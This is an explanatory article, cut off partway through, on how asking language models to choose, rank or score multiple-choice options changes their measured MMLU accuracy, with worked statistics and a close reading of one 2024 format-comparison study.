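# Choosing, ranking and scoring: how the answer format changes the measured accuracy of language models

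## Three ways of asking a model for the same answer

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model knows. The result is usually reported as accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Depending on the answer format, the model may have to name one option, rank all the options, or give each option a number. Changing the format often changes the measured accuracy by several percentage points, even when the questions and the model stay the same.

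The standard example of such a benchmark is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions across 57 subjects, with 14,079 of them in the test set. Students collected the questions by hand from free sources, such as practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, labelled A to D, and the answer key marks one as correct, called the gold answer. The key contains no information about the other three, so it can be used to mark a first choice right or wrong but not to determine which wrong option is the least bad.

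The prompt is the text given to the model. It often includes a few worked examples, which are questions with their answers filled in. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) lists these as exemplars and shots. MMLU sets aside five questions per subject for this purpose, hence the phrase "five-shot". Worked examples also demonstrate the answer format, so an evaluator who wants a ranking has to rewrite them and invent an order for the wrong options. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the generated text is. At temperature zero the model always continues with the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so repeated runs should give the same output, or nearly. After the model responds, a program called an extractor pulls out the final answer. If it finds no valid answer, the response is called an unscored output, and evaluators usually count it as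 wrong.

### One question in three formats

Take an invented MMLU-style question: "What is the capital of Australia?" The options are (A) Melbourne, (B) Canberra, (C) Perth and (D) Sydney, and the correct answer is B.

Under single selection, the model names one option. It earns a point for "B", the gold answer, and nothing for any other letter. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies marking methods from educational testing to language models, splits a procedure like this into a response mode (what the test-taker has to produce) and a scoring rule (how the grader turns it into points). Here the response mode is one letter and the scoring rule is one point for a match, which educators call number-right scoring. The letter doesn't show how the model rated the other options, so a model that gave Canberra nearly all the probability and one that gave Canberra and Sydney almost equal probability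 would both write "B".

In ordinal ranking, the model lists the options from best to worst without indicating how much better one is than the next. Suppose it writes "B, D, A, C". If the gold answer is B, the evaluator counts the question as right because B is in first place. If the gold answer is D, the list still shows that the model ranked it second, whereas single selection would record only a miss.

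Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, define a ranking as a strict ordering. No option ranks above itself. If B ranks above D, then D does not rank above B. If B ranks above D and D above A, then B ranks above A. They leave out ties for simplicity. A list of four different letters meets these conditions because each letter's position gives its rank, but a list that repeats a letter breaks them, and the evaluator then needs a policy for handling it.

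A model can also write a ranked list without being given options. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) have medical models list possible answers to open-ended questions, and they treat a single short answer as a list with one item. The gold answer can then be missing from the list, which cannot happen when a model ranks all four lettered options.

Under cardinal scoring, the model gives each option a number, and the option with the highest number counts as its answer. Suppose the output is "A 40, B 85, C 10, D 85". Unlike a ranking, these scores show how far apart the options are: Melbourne is far behind Canberra and only 30 points ahead of Perth. But B and D tie for the highest score, so the evaluator needs another rule to choose between them.

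| Format | Output | Option that counts | Result if the gold answer is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single selection | B | B | Right |
| Ordinal ranking | B, D, A, C | B | Right |
| Cardinal scoring | A 40, B 85, C 10, D 85 | B or D | Depends on the tie rule |

The simplest rule takes whichever tied option comes first in the question. That gives B, and the model gets the point. If the benchmark had printed Sydney as option A and Melbourne as option D, the same scores for the same cities would have lost it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, describe this problem in recommender systems, where software scores products or films for a user, and they set out three alternatives that do not depend on the printed order. An evaluator can break ties by a fixed code computed from the identity of each item, which gives one repeatable result. Or the evaluator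 can break them at random many times and average. The remaining alternative is to calculate that average exactly. If *a* options score higher than the gold answer, and the gold answer belongs to a group of *t* options with equal scores, then the chance that it lands among the first *N* places is

max(0, min(*t*, *N* − *a*)) / *t*.

In the example, no option scores higher than Canberra, so *a* is 0, and *t* is 2. The formula gives 1/2 for first place, so the question contributes half a point. If the model had given all four options the same score, the formula would give 1/4, which is the expected score from blind guessing. That seems right, because such a response does not distinguish between the options.

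Some evaluators prefer to give a tied gold answer a single rank. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) compares an optimistic rank, which puts the correct item at the top of its tied group, with a pessimistic rank, which puts it at the bottom. For Canberra these are 1 and 2. The paper recommends a "realistic" rank between the two, here 1.5. The choice of rule matters more if models often produce ties, a question for the later discussion of scoring.

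### Hit rate and mean reciprocal rank

A ranked list allows more than one measure of success. The hit rate at *N* is the share of questions whose gold answer is among the model's first *N* options. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, write it for *n* questions as

H(*N*) = (1/*n*) × (number of questions with *r* ≤ *N*),

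where *r* is the position of the gold answer. The hit rate at 1 is the first-place accuracy, and it is the only one of these figures that is comparable with accuracy under single selection. The hit rate at 2 gives the model two attempts, so it can never be lower than the hit rate at 1 and is usually higher.

Mean reciprocal rank uses the whole list. Each question scores 1 divided by the position of the gold answer, and the measure is the average of those scores. It has long been used to evaluate question-answering systems. NIST's *Reciprocal Rank*, a slide from the US standards institute's text-retrieval programme, gives the same definition, with a score of 0 when the system returns no correct response. The measure is most sensitive near the top of the list. Moving the gold answer from second place to first adds 1/2 to a question's score, while moving it from fourth to third adds only 1/12.

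Both measures need a baseline. If a model ordered the options at random, the gold answer would be equally likely to stand in each position, and Hoyt and colleagues show that the expected hit rate is then *N* divided by the number of options. For four options this gives 25% at 1, 50% at 2 and 75% at 3. (At 4 it is 100% for any complete list, so nobody reports it.) Under the same assumption the expected mean reciprocal rank is

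(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 25/48, or about 0.52.

So an accuracy of 52% on four-option questions is about twice the chance level, and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52 is worth nothing.

A high hit rate can be no better than chance. Suppose a model ranks four options on each of four questions, and the gold answers are in positions 1, 1, 2 and 4. Its hit rate is 50% at 1, 75% at 2 and 75% at 3, and its mean reciprocal rank is 0.69. Guessing would also give an expected hit rate of 75% at 3. Hoyt and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts the chance level from the measured value and divides the result by 1 minus the chance level, so that 0 means chance performance and 1 means a perfect score. The corrected hit rates are 0.33, 0.50 and 0, and the corrected mean reciprocal rank is about 0.35.

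### What a stable ordering would imply

Suppose that for each question the model has one strict ordering of the four options, that this ordering is the same in every answer format, and that the model's output follows it. Under single selection, the model names the top option. Under ordinal ranking, it lists that option first. Under cardinal scoring, it gives higher-ranked options higher numbers, so the top option alone gets the highest. The three formats therefore produce the same answer to every question and the same accuracy. Zhao and colleagues rely on this when they call the first place in a ranking "logically congruent" with a single choice, and they compare the formats on MMLU on that basis.

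The argument holds even if the model's ordering is wrong. A model that consistently ranks Sydney above Canberra as the capital of Australia will get that question wrong in all three formats. When the questions are the same, a single stable ordering predicts exactly zero difference in first-place accuracy between formats, so any difference means that something else affected the result on at least some of those questions. Sample size matters only when judging whether the difference would recur on other questions.

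The difference in accuracy between formats does not identify its cause. The model may order the options differently when the prompt asks for a list. It may rank two options equally, in which case each format breaks the tie in its own way. It may have an ordering but fail to express it, for instance by rounding two close scores to 85 or by writing something that the extractor cannot read. At a temperature above zero, the answer can also change by chance between two runs of the same prompt. A five-point gap could come from any of these causes or a mixture of them.

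A model can also have the same accuracy in two formats while giving different answers. Out of 100 questions, it could get 70 right by choosing and 70 right by ranking, but only 50 right both ways, in which case its answer changed on at least 40 of them. A five-point gap in accuracy means that the answers differed on at least 5% of the questions. The true share may be far larger, because changes from right to wrong cancel out changes from wrong to right, and a switch between two wrong options does not affect accuracy.

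Comparing the answers question by question is therefore the stronger test. *Check The Scoreboard* requires that the option a model names under single selection also receive the highest weight, or tie for it, when the model distributes weights over all the options. Allowing ties makes this check somewhat lenient. For example, the scores "A 40, B 85, C 10, D 85" would pass whether the model had earlier chosen Canberra or Sydney.

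### Where the numbers come from

"Giving each option a number" covers several procedures. In joint scoring, the model sees all the options together and scores them in one response. For example, the prompt in *Check The Scoreboard* asks for one weight per option and requires the weights to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. The sample scores for the Australian question add up to 220. This is fine if they are only marks out of 100, but they can't be probabilities, because exactly one of the four cities is the capital and the total would have to be 100%.

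In isolated scoring, each option goes to the model in a separate request, without the others. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) uses a version in which the prompt gives the question and one hypothesis, such as "The correct answer is Canberra", and asks for a brief analysis followed by a score from 0 to 100. The evaluator discards missing or out-of-range scores, picks the option with the highest remaining score, and breaks ties by a fixed rule that ignores the displayed position. If no valid score remains, the question counts as unscored.

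Scoring each option in isolation prevents the order of the options from influencing the model, but it also prevents the model from comparing them. The model may give Sydney 85 because Sydney sounds plausible by itself, when it would have given a lower score with Canberra listed alongside. An option such as "all of the above" has no clear meaning on its own. Isolated scoring also relies more on the supposed stable ordering than joint scoring does, because an 85 in one request has to mean the same as an 85 in another.

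In both procedures the model writes its scores as text. Evaluators can also read probabilities from the model without having it write anything. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and it generates text by selecting from those tokens. Hendrycks and colleagues used these probabilities for the original MMLU results with GPT-3. Their prompt ended in "Answer:", and they counted whichever of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" had the highest probability as the model's prediction. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes a similar method called cloze prompting, where the prompt ends in an unfinished sentence such as "The most correct answer choice is" and the evaluator computes the probability of each of the four letters as its completion.

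A written score of 85 and a probability of 0.85 are different quantities. The score is text that the model generates about Canberra, and models may favour round numbers when writing it, as people do. The probability is the chance that the next token after a particular prompt is "B". It has many decimal places, so exact ties should be rare. Every option gets a probability, even though the model is asked for only one choice. If the model would begin its response with one of the four letters, the most probable letter is the one it would write at temperature zero.

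That condition does not always hold. A model that starts with a sentence of reasoning is not about to output an answer letter at the first position, so probabilities read there may have little relation to its eventual answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) accepts both generated letters and option probabilities as valid ways to run a multiple-choice test, if the prompt format and the position where the evaluator reads the probabilities fit the method's assumptions.

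## The experiment that compared choosing, ranking and scoring on MMLU

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues gave five models the same MMLU questions in all three formats to test whether accuracy stayed the same. Four models were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate when they ranked or scored the options than when they picked one. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was about 5 points more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment as a side check in a six-page workshop paper published in August 2024. The paper is mostly about whether a model's rankings stay consistent when the options are reordered or one is removed. The format comparison takes up only one table and two short paragraphs and leaves out many details, but it is still the most direct comparison of the three formats.

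### Design and results

Zhao and colleagues took the first 20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, for a total of 1,140, or about 8% of the test set. Every subject therefore counts equally, however many questions it has in the full benchmark. The first 20 are not a random sample, so if the early questions in a subject are unusually easy, accuracy will be a little high in every format. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the temperature was zero.

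The experiment tested Meta's Llama-3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B and Qwen1.5-110B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The number before the B in a name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All five models date from early 2024 and newer ones have long since surpassed them, so the results describe that generation. The table gives accuracy under single selection and the hit rates at 1, 2 and 3 under the other two formats, all in per cent.

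| Model | Single selection | Ranking, at 1 | Ranking, at 2 | Ranking, at 3 | Scoring, at 1 | Scoring, at 2 | Scoring, at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 77.3 | 72.1 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 73.9 | 87.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 78.0 | 72.2 | 85.5 | 91.6 | 70.4 | 83.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 76.5 | 71.7 | 85.9 | 93.2 | 71.8 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 62.1 | 81.0 | 91.6 | 61.1 | 80.7 | 91.4 |
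| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 96.9 | 82.7 | 92.4 | 96.8 |

Ranking lowers the measured accuracy of the first four models by similar amounts, between 4.8 and 5.8 points. The loss from scoring varies more, from 3.4 points for Llama-3-70B to 7.6 for Qwen1.5-72B. GPT-4o gains 5.6 points from ranking and 4.6 from scoring.

Ranking and scoring give first-place accuracies less than 2 points apart for every model, and neither format is consistently better. Llama-3-70B does 1.8 points better with scoring than with ranking, Qwen1.5-72B does 1.8 points worse, and Qwen1.5-110B differs by 0.1 points. The main contrast is therefore between choosing one option and ranking or scoring all four.

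Zhao and colleagues conclude that language models are sensitive to the format of a question. They also describe ranking as the harder task, because it requires more information. That fits the results for four of the models, but it doesn't explain why the top-ranked option should be correct less often than the chosen one. A model could put the option it would have chosen at the top and guess the order of the other three without losing accuracy.

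### Where the right answer went

The hit rates at 2 and 3 show where the gold answer was ranked when a wrong option came first. Llama-3-70B ranked the gold answer first on 72.1% of the questions and second on 13.5%, the difference between its hit rates at 2 and 1. So on the 27.9% of questions where it ranked a wrong option first, it ranked the gold answer second about 48% of the time. Ordering the remaining three options at random would have given 33%.

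That is 154 of 318 misses, where chance would give 106. The other models' rates are similar under ranking, from 48% for Qwen1.5-72B to 52% for GPT-4o. The range is wider under scoring, from 45% to 56%. All of these rates are well above the one third expected by chance, so the lists contain some information about the gold answer even when the first place is wrong.

After second place, the models seem to rank the remaining options no better than chance. When Llama-3-70B put the gold answer in neither of the first two places, it ranked it third 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 42% for Qwen1.5-72B and 60% for GPT-4o, but these percentages are based on only about 165 and 89 questions respectively. The average across all five models is also 52%. These figures assume that every list was complete. If some responses were unscored and counted as misses throughout, the true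 figures are somewhat higher. On the same assumption, the mean reciprocal rank under ranking is 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.77 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.83 for each of the other three, compared with 0.52 for a random order.

Llama-3-70B got 59 fewer questions right by ranking than by choosing. It ranked the gold answer second on 154 questions, so the entire loss could come from questions where it chose the right answer but ranked it second. Many more answers could also have changed between the two formats, with gains partly offsetting losses. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the answers to individual questions, which Zhao and colleagues do not report.

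### Changing the labels instead of the format

Zhao and colleagues partly checked whether any change to the prompt would move accuracy by 5 points. They reran the ranking test with the options labelled (1) to (4), then with I to IV, and changed the worked examples to match. First-place accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Model | A to D | (1) to (4) | I to IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 72.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
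| Qwen1.5-72B | 72.2 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 71.7 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

Replacing the original letters with other labels changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points, for Qwen1.5-72B with Roman numerals. The average change, ignoring direction, was 0.75 points, about a seventh of the 5.3-point average change from single selection to ranking.

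New labels still rearranged many of the lists. Zhao and colleagues measured how similar each model's rankings were before and after the change, on a scale where 1 means identical. For Llama-3-70B with numbers, the average similarity was 0.866. Elsewhere in the paper, they calculate similarity by counting the edits that turn one list into the other, dividing by twice the number of options, and subtracting the result from 1. If they used the same formula here, the smallest possible change, swapping two neighbouring options, takes two edits and gives a similarity of 0.75. An average of 0.866 would then mean that between about 18% and 54% of the model's rankings changed, with the low figure assuming that every changed list changed as much as possible and the high figure that each changed as little as possible. The model's accuracy moved by 0.8 points.

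The label test covers only ranking, so it doesn't show whether single selection is equally stable under new labels. This matters because single selection is the format whose results differ from those of the other two.

### How much the missing counts matter

Each of the 1,140 questions is worth about 0.09 percentage points, so readers can calculate the counts from the percentages. Llama-3-70B got 881 questions right by choosing and 822 by ranking, a net loss of 59. A statistical test is needed to judge whether a similar loss would appear on other questions of the same kind. The test should be paired because the model answered the same questions in both formats.

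The usual choice is McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where the model was right in one format and wrong in the other. Let *b* be the number of questions that the model got right by choosing and wrong by ranking, and *c* the number that it got wrong by choosing and right by ranking. If the format makes no real difference, a change in one direction is as likely as a change in the other, and the quantity

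*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. For Llama-3-70B, *b* − *c* is 59. Zhao and colleagues do not report *b* and *c* themselves, and the strength of the evidence depends on their sum. The table shows four possibilities, with the 95% margin for the loss in accuracy.

| Right to wrong (*b*) | Wrong to right (*c*) | Total | *z* | Loss in points, 95% interval |
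|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 59 | 7.68 | 3.9 to 6.5 |
| 109 | 50 | 159 | 4.68 | 3.0 to 7.3 |
| 246 | 187 | 433 | 2.84 | 1.6 to 8.7 |
| 318 | 259 | 577 | 2.46 | 1.1 to 9.3 |

The bottom row shows the largest values of *b* and *c* that the totals allow. Llama-3-70B got 318 questions wrong by ranking and 259 wrong by choosing, so *b* can be at most 318 and *c* at most 259. These values would mean that the model got no question wrong in both formats, which is implausible. The row above assumes that success in one format is unrelated to success in the other. Even that is too pessimistic, because a question that is hard in one format tends to be hard in the other. Yet *z* is above 1.96 in every row, so the loss is statistically significant at the 5% level whatever the missing counts are.

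The same worst-case calculation gives a *z* of at least 2.08 for the difference between single selection and ranking in each of the other four models, with GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest. The difference between single selection and scoring also passes in four of the five models. In the fifth, Llama-3-70B, the net loss is 39 questions, which passes only if no more than 395 questions changed between right and wrong. That seems likely but isn't certain. Ranking and scoring are much harder to tell apart. For Llama-3-70B they differ by 20 questions, which passes only if no more than 104 changed.

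Some more recent work reports the paired test directly. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026), which studies how to select one answer from several candidates, gives an exact McNemar p-value for each comparison. This is the probability of a difference at least that large if changes were equally likely in both directions. A difference of 3.03 points on 198 questions has a p-value of 0.21 and could easily be chance, while a smaller difference of 2.69 points on 12,032 questions has a p-value of about 3 in a billion billion.

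Still, the four losses in the Zhao result are not independent confirmations, because the models answered the same questions from the same kind of prompt. A badly worded ranking prompt could have hurt all of them. The totals also don't show how often the format changed whether an answer was right. For Llama-3-70B, anywhere from 5% to 51% of the questions could have switched between right and wrong.

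### The GPT-4o exception

GPT-4o got 64 more questions right by ranking than by choosing. A stronger model may handle a more demanding format better. But GPT-4o's score for choosing also looks too low, because at 78.1% it is level with that of Qwen1.5-72B, a model GPT-4o beats by 11.5 points when both rank the answers.

OpenAI's own figures are much higher. Its public evaluation library, *simple-evals*, lists 87.2% on MMLU for the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Zhao and colleagues used. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives 88.0% for GPT-4o without naming the version. Zhao and colleagues used fewer questions, but the sampling margin on their 1,140 questions is about 2.4 points either way, too small to explain a difference of about 9 points. The methods also differed. The *simple-evals* prompt has no worked examples and lets the model write out its reasoning before it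 answers, a technique called chain of thought.

Some of the 9 points are therefore to be expected. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) tested many models on all 57 subjects, using the same five worked examples per subject and having the models answer with a letter. They measured 82.4% for an earlier GPT-4, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported. They also note that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with a chain-of-thought method and 83.7% with ordinary five-example prompting. Gaps of 4 to 6 points between a developer's best figure and a plain letter test are therefore not unusual, but GPT-4o's is larger. For Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, Mai and Liang got 79.3% and 77.4%, close to the 77.3% and 78.0% in the Zhao table, so the single-selection test seems to have worked normally for those two models.

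GPT-4o may have given answers that the extractor could not read. Mai and Liang had this problem with Anthropic's Claude 3 models, which replied in full sentences until the prompt told them to answer with a single letter. If GPT-4o had really scored 83.7% by choosing, the same as by ranking, an extractor that failed on about 76 of its 1,140 responses would have lowered the reported accuracy to 78.1%, assuming those responses were right as often as the rest.

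The paper does not give enough detail to check this. Zhao and colleagues name the model versions, the temperature, the questions and the number of worked examples. They do not print their prompts or say how they extracted the answers, how they counted unscored outputs, or whether the models could reason before answering. Their only figure on faulty output comes from a pilot test, in which fewer than 1% of rankings repeated an option. For the scoring format, they also omit the range of scores and the tie rule. The tie rule could affect the results considerably. In the isolated-scoring test by Hanna and Feng, also on 1,140 MMLU questions, it could shift one small model's accuracy by almost 19 points.

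If 87.2% is the right figure for GPT-4o's accuracy when choosing, then ranking lowers its accuracy by 3.5 points, and it behaves much like the other four models. If its accuracy when choosing without written reasoning is nearer 83%, the format makes almost no difference. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the question sets and prompts differ, but GPT-4o's apparent exception is still weak evidence that strong models do better when they rank.

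A companion paper, *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024), reports an experiment in which ten copies of a model voted on each of 5,700 MMLU questions, using either ranked or scored ballots. The experiment had no single-selection condition, so it cannot confirm the main contrast. But one of its voting rules takes a single ranked ballot at random, which repeats the ranking part of the format test on five times as many questions. Under this rule, Llama-3-70B scored 73.3% and Qwen1.5-110B 72.8%, each within about a point of its score in the format test. A different version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60.8%, compared with 62.1% in the format test. The fourth shared model is harder to place, since the results table calls it Qwen2-72B and the appendix calls it Qwen1.5-72B. The agreement is reassuring, especially since the voting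 experiment ran at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 rather than zero.

GPT-4, however, got only 75.6% with one ranked ballot and 80.7% with scored ballots from all ten voters. Zhao and colleagues note that scored ballots gave much better results even with a single voter. OpenAI reports 85.4% for this version of GPT-4 in *simple-evals*. Again an OpenAI model has one oddly low result, this time in the ranking format, where GPT-4o had done best. If strong models were generally good at ranking, GPT-4 should have done well in that format too.

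In the voting experiment, Zhao and colleagues dropped a question unless all ten ballots were complete and in the right form. For Llama-3-70B, this left 5,110 of the 5,700 questions with ranked ballots and 3,909 with scored ones. The share of faulty ballots must be smaller than the share of dropped questions, because one faulty ballot in ten was enough to remove a question. The two accuracies still come from different sets of questions, and the same could be true of any format comparison that discards faulty output.

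### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full three-way comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Check The Scoreboard*, which tested 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,000 MMLU questions and two other benchmarks. It compares choosing one option with giving a probability for every option, but it doesn't test ranking. It grades the probabilities with the Brier score, which measures how far they are from full confidence in the gold answer, so it doesn't report first-place accuracy.

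One check in *Check The Scoreboard* resembles the label test. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, it compares the order of the 31 models under ordinary single selection with their order after the test is changed. Replacing the letters with numbers barely changed the order (a correlation of 0.98), while asking for a probability for each option lowered the correlation to 0.86. This agrees with the Zhao finding that the format matters more than the labels, although part of the drop must come from the new marking rule.

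*Check The Scoreboard* also reworded the single-selection prompt without changing its meaning, and the results make the five-point losses harder to interpret. On MMLU, 29 of the 31 models moved by less than 2 points, but Llama 3.1 405B rose from 68.9% to 79.4% and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 75.4% to 68.8%. The 405B model's gain is larger than any format effect in the Zhao table, though the format stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues report only one result per model and format, with no reworded prompts for comparison. For any single model, and GPT-4o in particular, the difference they measured could be due to the wording of the prompts as well as the format.

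## How a model writes a ranked list, and why its first place can differ from its single choice

A language model writes a ranked list from left to right, one token at a time, so it commits to a first place before it writes the rest of the list. Later entries cannot change whether that first place is correct. If ranking lowers first-place accuracy, the cause must be the prompt or something the model computes or writes before the first label.

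### One label at a time

Suppose the model answers the question about Australia's capital with "B, D, A, C". Ignoring the commas, the probability of that list is a product of four probabilities:

P(B, D, A, C) = P(B | prompt) × P(D | prompt, B) × P(A | prompt, B, D) × P(C | prompt, B, D, A).

The vertical bar means "given". First-place accuracy depends only on the first factor. The last factor should be close to 1, because C is the only letter left. *FIRST* (Reddy, Doo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same step-by-step process in models that sort search results by relevance.

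Each later label depends heavily on the earlier ones. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined the internal computations of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B while the models listed three answers from memory, such as three cities in a country. At every step, the models first raised the scores of all three answers, including those already written, and then lowered the scores of the written ones in the late layers. The earlier answers also helped the models recall new ones. When Yan and Jia added noise to the internal representation of the earlier answers, the probability of the next answer changed by about 0.55 or more on average. They studied only lists in which all three answers were correct, and the models had no lettered options to sort, so the details may differ on MMLU.

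A model may also work out much of the order before it writes the first label. By then it has computed a score, called a logit, for every label. Reddy and colleagues compared the order of these logits with the list the model then wrote. The two agreed considerably more often in RankZephyr, a model trained to rank passages, than in a general pretrained model. Laftchiev, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *SPD*, trained a small add-on network to read the entire order from a model's internal state before the model wrote any label. On Meta's internal data, this order and a written list both had an AUC (the chance that a relevant item ranks above an irrelevant one) of 0.591.

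A good part of that result comes from training. On a set of Amazon beauty products, an untrained model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote lists with an AUC of 0.512, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Laftchiev and colleagues got 0.617 from a model of the same size after training it on a larger model's rankings. The models in the MMLU format test were general chat models, so their first-step logits are probably a weaker guide to the rest of the list. But if a model does prepare the full order in advance, the extra work could affect the first label. This is one way ranking could be harder even at first place, though neither experiment tests it.

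### The prompt changes before the first label

A single-selection prompt calls for one letter and includes five worked examples that each end in one letter. A ranking prompt calls for a list, and its five examples each end in a list. At temperature zero, the model writes the most probable label in both cases, but it computes the probabilities from different text.

A small shift in probability can change the answer when two options are close. Say the single-selection prompt gives Canberra 0.50 and Sydney 0.30, while the ranking prompt gives them 0.39 and 0.41. The model chooses Canberra but ranks Sydney first. If Canberra had started at 0.90, the same shift would not have changed the answer. Such changes should therefore be most common when the model is nearly undecided, and they would usually leave the original choice in second place. The hit rates on MMLU are consistent with this, since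 the gold answer was second in about half of the cases where a wrong option came first.

Another problem is that the worked examples list the wrong options in an invented order. Three wrong options can be ordered in six ways, so five examples allow 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, all equally consistent with MMLU's answer key. Zhao and colleagues do not print their prompts, so the orders they used are unknown. Their companion paper on voting does not print its prompts either, but it links to its code.

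Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, print an example of a ranked answer. The question asks which home entertainment equipment requires cable, and the sample answer ranks television first, followed by substation, radio shack and cabinet. The explanation describes both the substation and the radio shack as unrelated to home entertainment, and gives no reason for ranking the substation higher. Wang and colleagues then had language models generate more examples from templates like this one, with minimal human checking.

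Inventing an order for the wrong options in the worked lists probably affects mainly the places below first, because every list still begins with the correct option. It could also affect the first label. For example, if an evaluator puts the wrong options in alphabetical order, the lists will look like "A, B, C, D" and "B, A, C, D", and a model might learn the alphabetical pattern along with the format.

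### When choosing and ranking agree

The Plackett-Luce model describes an ideal case in which ranking and single choice agree. *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2018) explains it as repeated selection, in which a ranker chooses one option from the full set, removes it, and chooses again from what is left until the list is complete. Each option has a fixed positive weight, and its chance of selection at each step is its weight divided by the total weight of the remaining options. The first step is a single choice from the full set, so each option is as likely to be ranked first as to be the single choice.

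Give Canberra a weight of 0.50, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.15 and Perth 0.05. The chance of the list "Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth" is

0.50 × (0.30 / 0.50) × (0.15 / 0.20) = 0.225.

Sydney comes first with probability 0.30. To find its chance of coming second, take each of the other options in first place and add up the results:

0.50 × (0.30 / 0.50) + 0.15 × (0.30 / 0.85) + 0.05 × (0.30 / 0.95) ≈ 0.369.

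Sydney therefore lands in the top two with probability 0.669, or about 0.67.

| Option | First place | Second place | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.500 | 0.329 | 0.829 |
| Sydney | 0.300 | 0.369 | 0.669 |
| Melbourne | 0.150 | 0.222 | 0.372 |
| Perth | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.130 |

These chances apply when the model samples in proportion to the weights. At temperature zero it would always choose Canberra and list the options from highest weight to lowest. In either case, each option is as likely to be ranked first as to be chosen, as long as the weights are the same under both prompts. A ranking prompt may change the weights, and then first place can change even if the model still follows the Plackett-Luce rule.

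For the places below first, the ranking model also assumes Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, as *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) states it, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. In the example, Sydney is twice as likely as Melbourne at the first step (0.30 against 0.15) and still twice as likely after Canberra is removed (0.60 against 0.30). A language model would behave this way if the only effect of writing a label were to suppress that label. But Yan and Jia found that written answers also help to promote new ones, which could change the odds among the remaining answers.

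Language models often violate the axiom. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about the importance of family. With every answer available, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important", odds of 12 to 1. If the option "not at all important" is removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1, even though that option had received almost no probability. *Prism-1* (2026) reports that adding one irrelevant option moved 2 to 10 percentage points of probability among the existing options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six conditions for rational choice and found that models did worst on this one.

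On MMLU, both formats show the same four options before the first label, so a violation of the axiom does not by itself make the first place differ from the single choice, but it does matter from the second label on. People's rankings show a similar pattern. When Ragain and Ugander fitted several statistical models to data such as election ballots and sushi preferences, the models that relax the axiom predicted the first entry about as well as Plackett-Luce did and the later entries much better.

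### Four tests of consistency

Zhao and colleagues directly tested whether the five models had a stable ordering, using the same 1,140 questions at temperature zero. The table gives their main results in per cent. In the bottom row, the first two figures are the random baselines they reported, and the rest come from counting the possible orders.

| Model | Same winner after swapping a pair | Transitivity score | Similarity after removing a random wrong option | Same top option, worst-first | Same full order, worst-first |
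|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6 | 94.6 | 66.3 | 73.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 73.4 | 96.3 | 75.2 | 70.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 82.8 | 96.9 | 74.6 | 70.7 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.0 | 94.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 44.6 |
| Random answers | 49.9 | 59.4 | 67 or more | 25.0 | 4.2 |

**Asymmetry** fails when a model ranks each of two options above the other. To test it, Zhao and colleagues showed the model two options at a time, in both orders. GPT-4o picked the same option both times for only 67.1% of pairs. For the other 32.9%, it picked the same position both times, either first or second.

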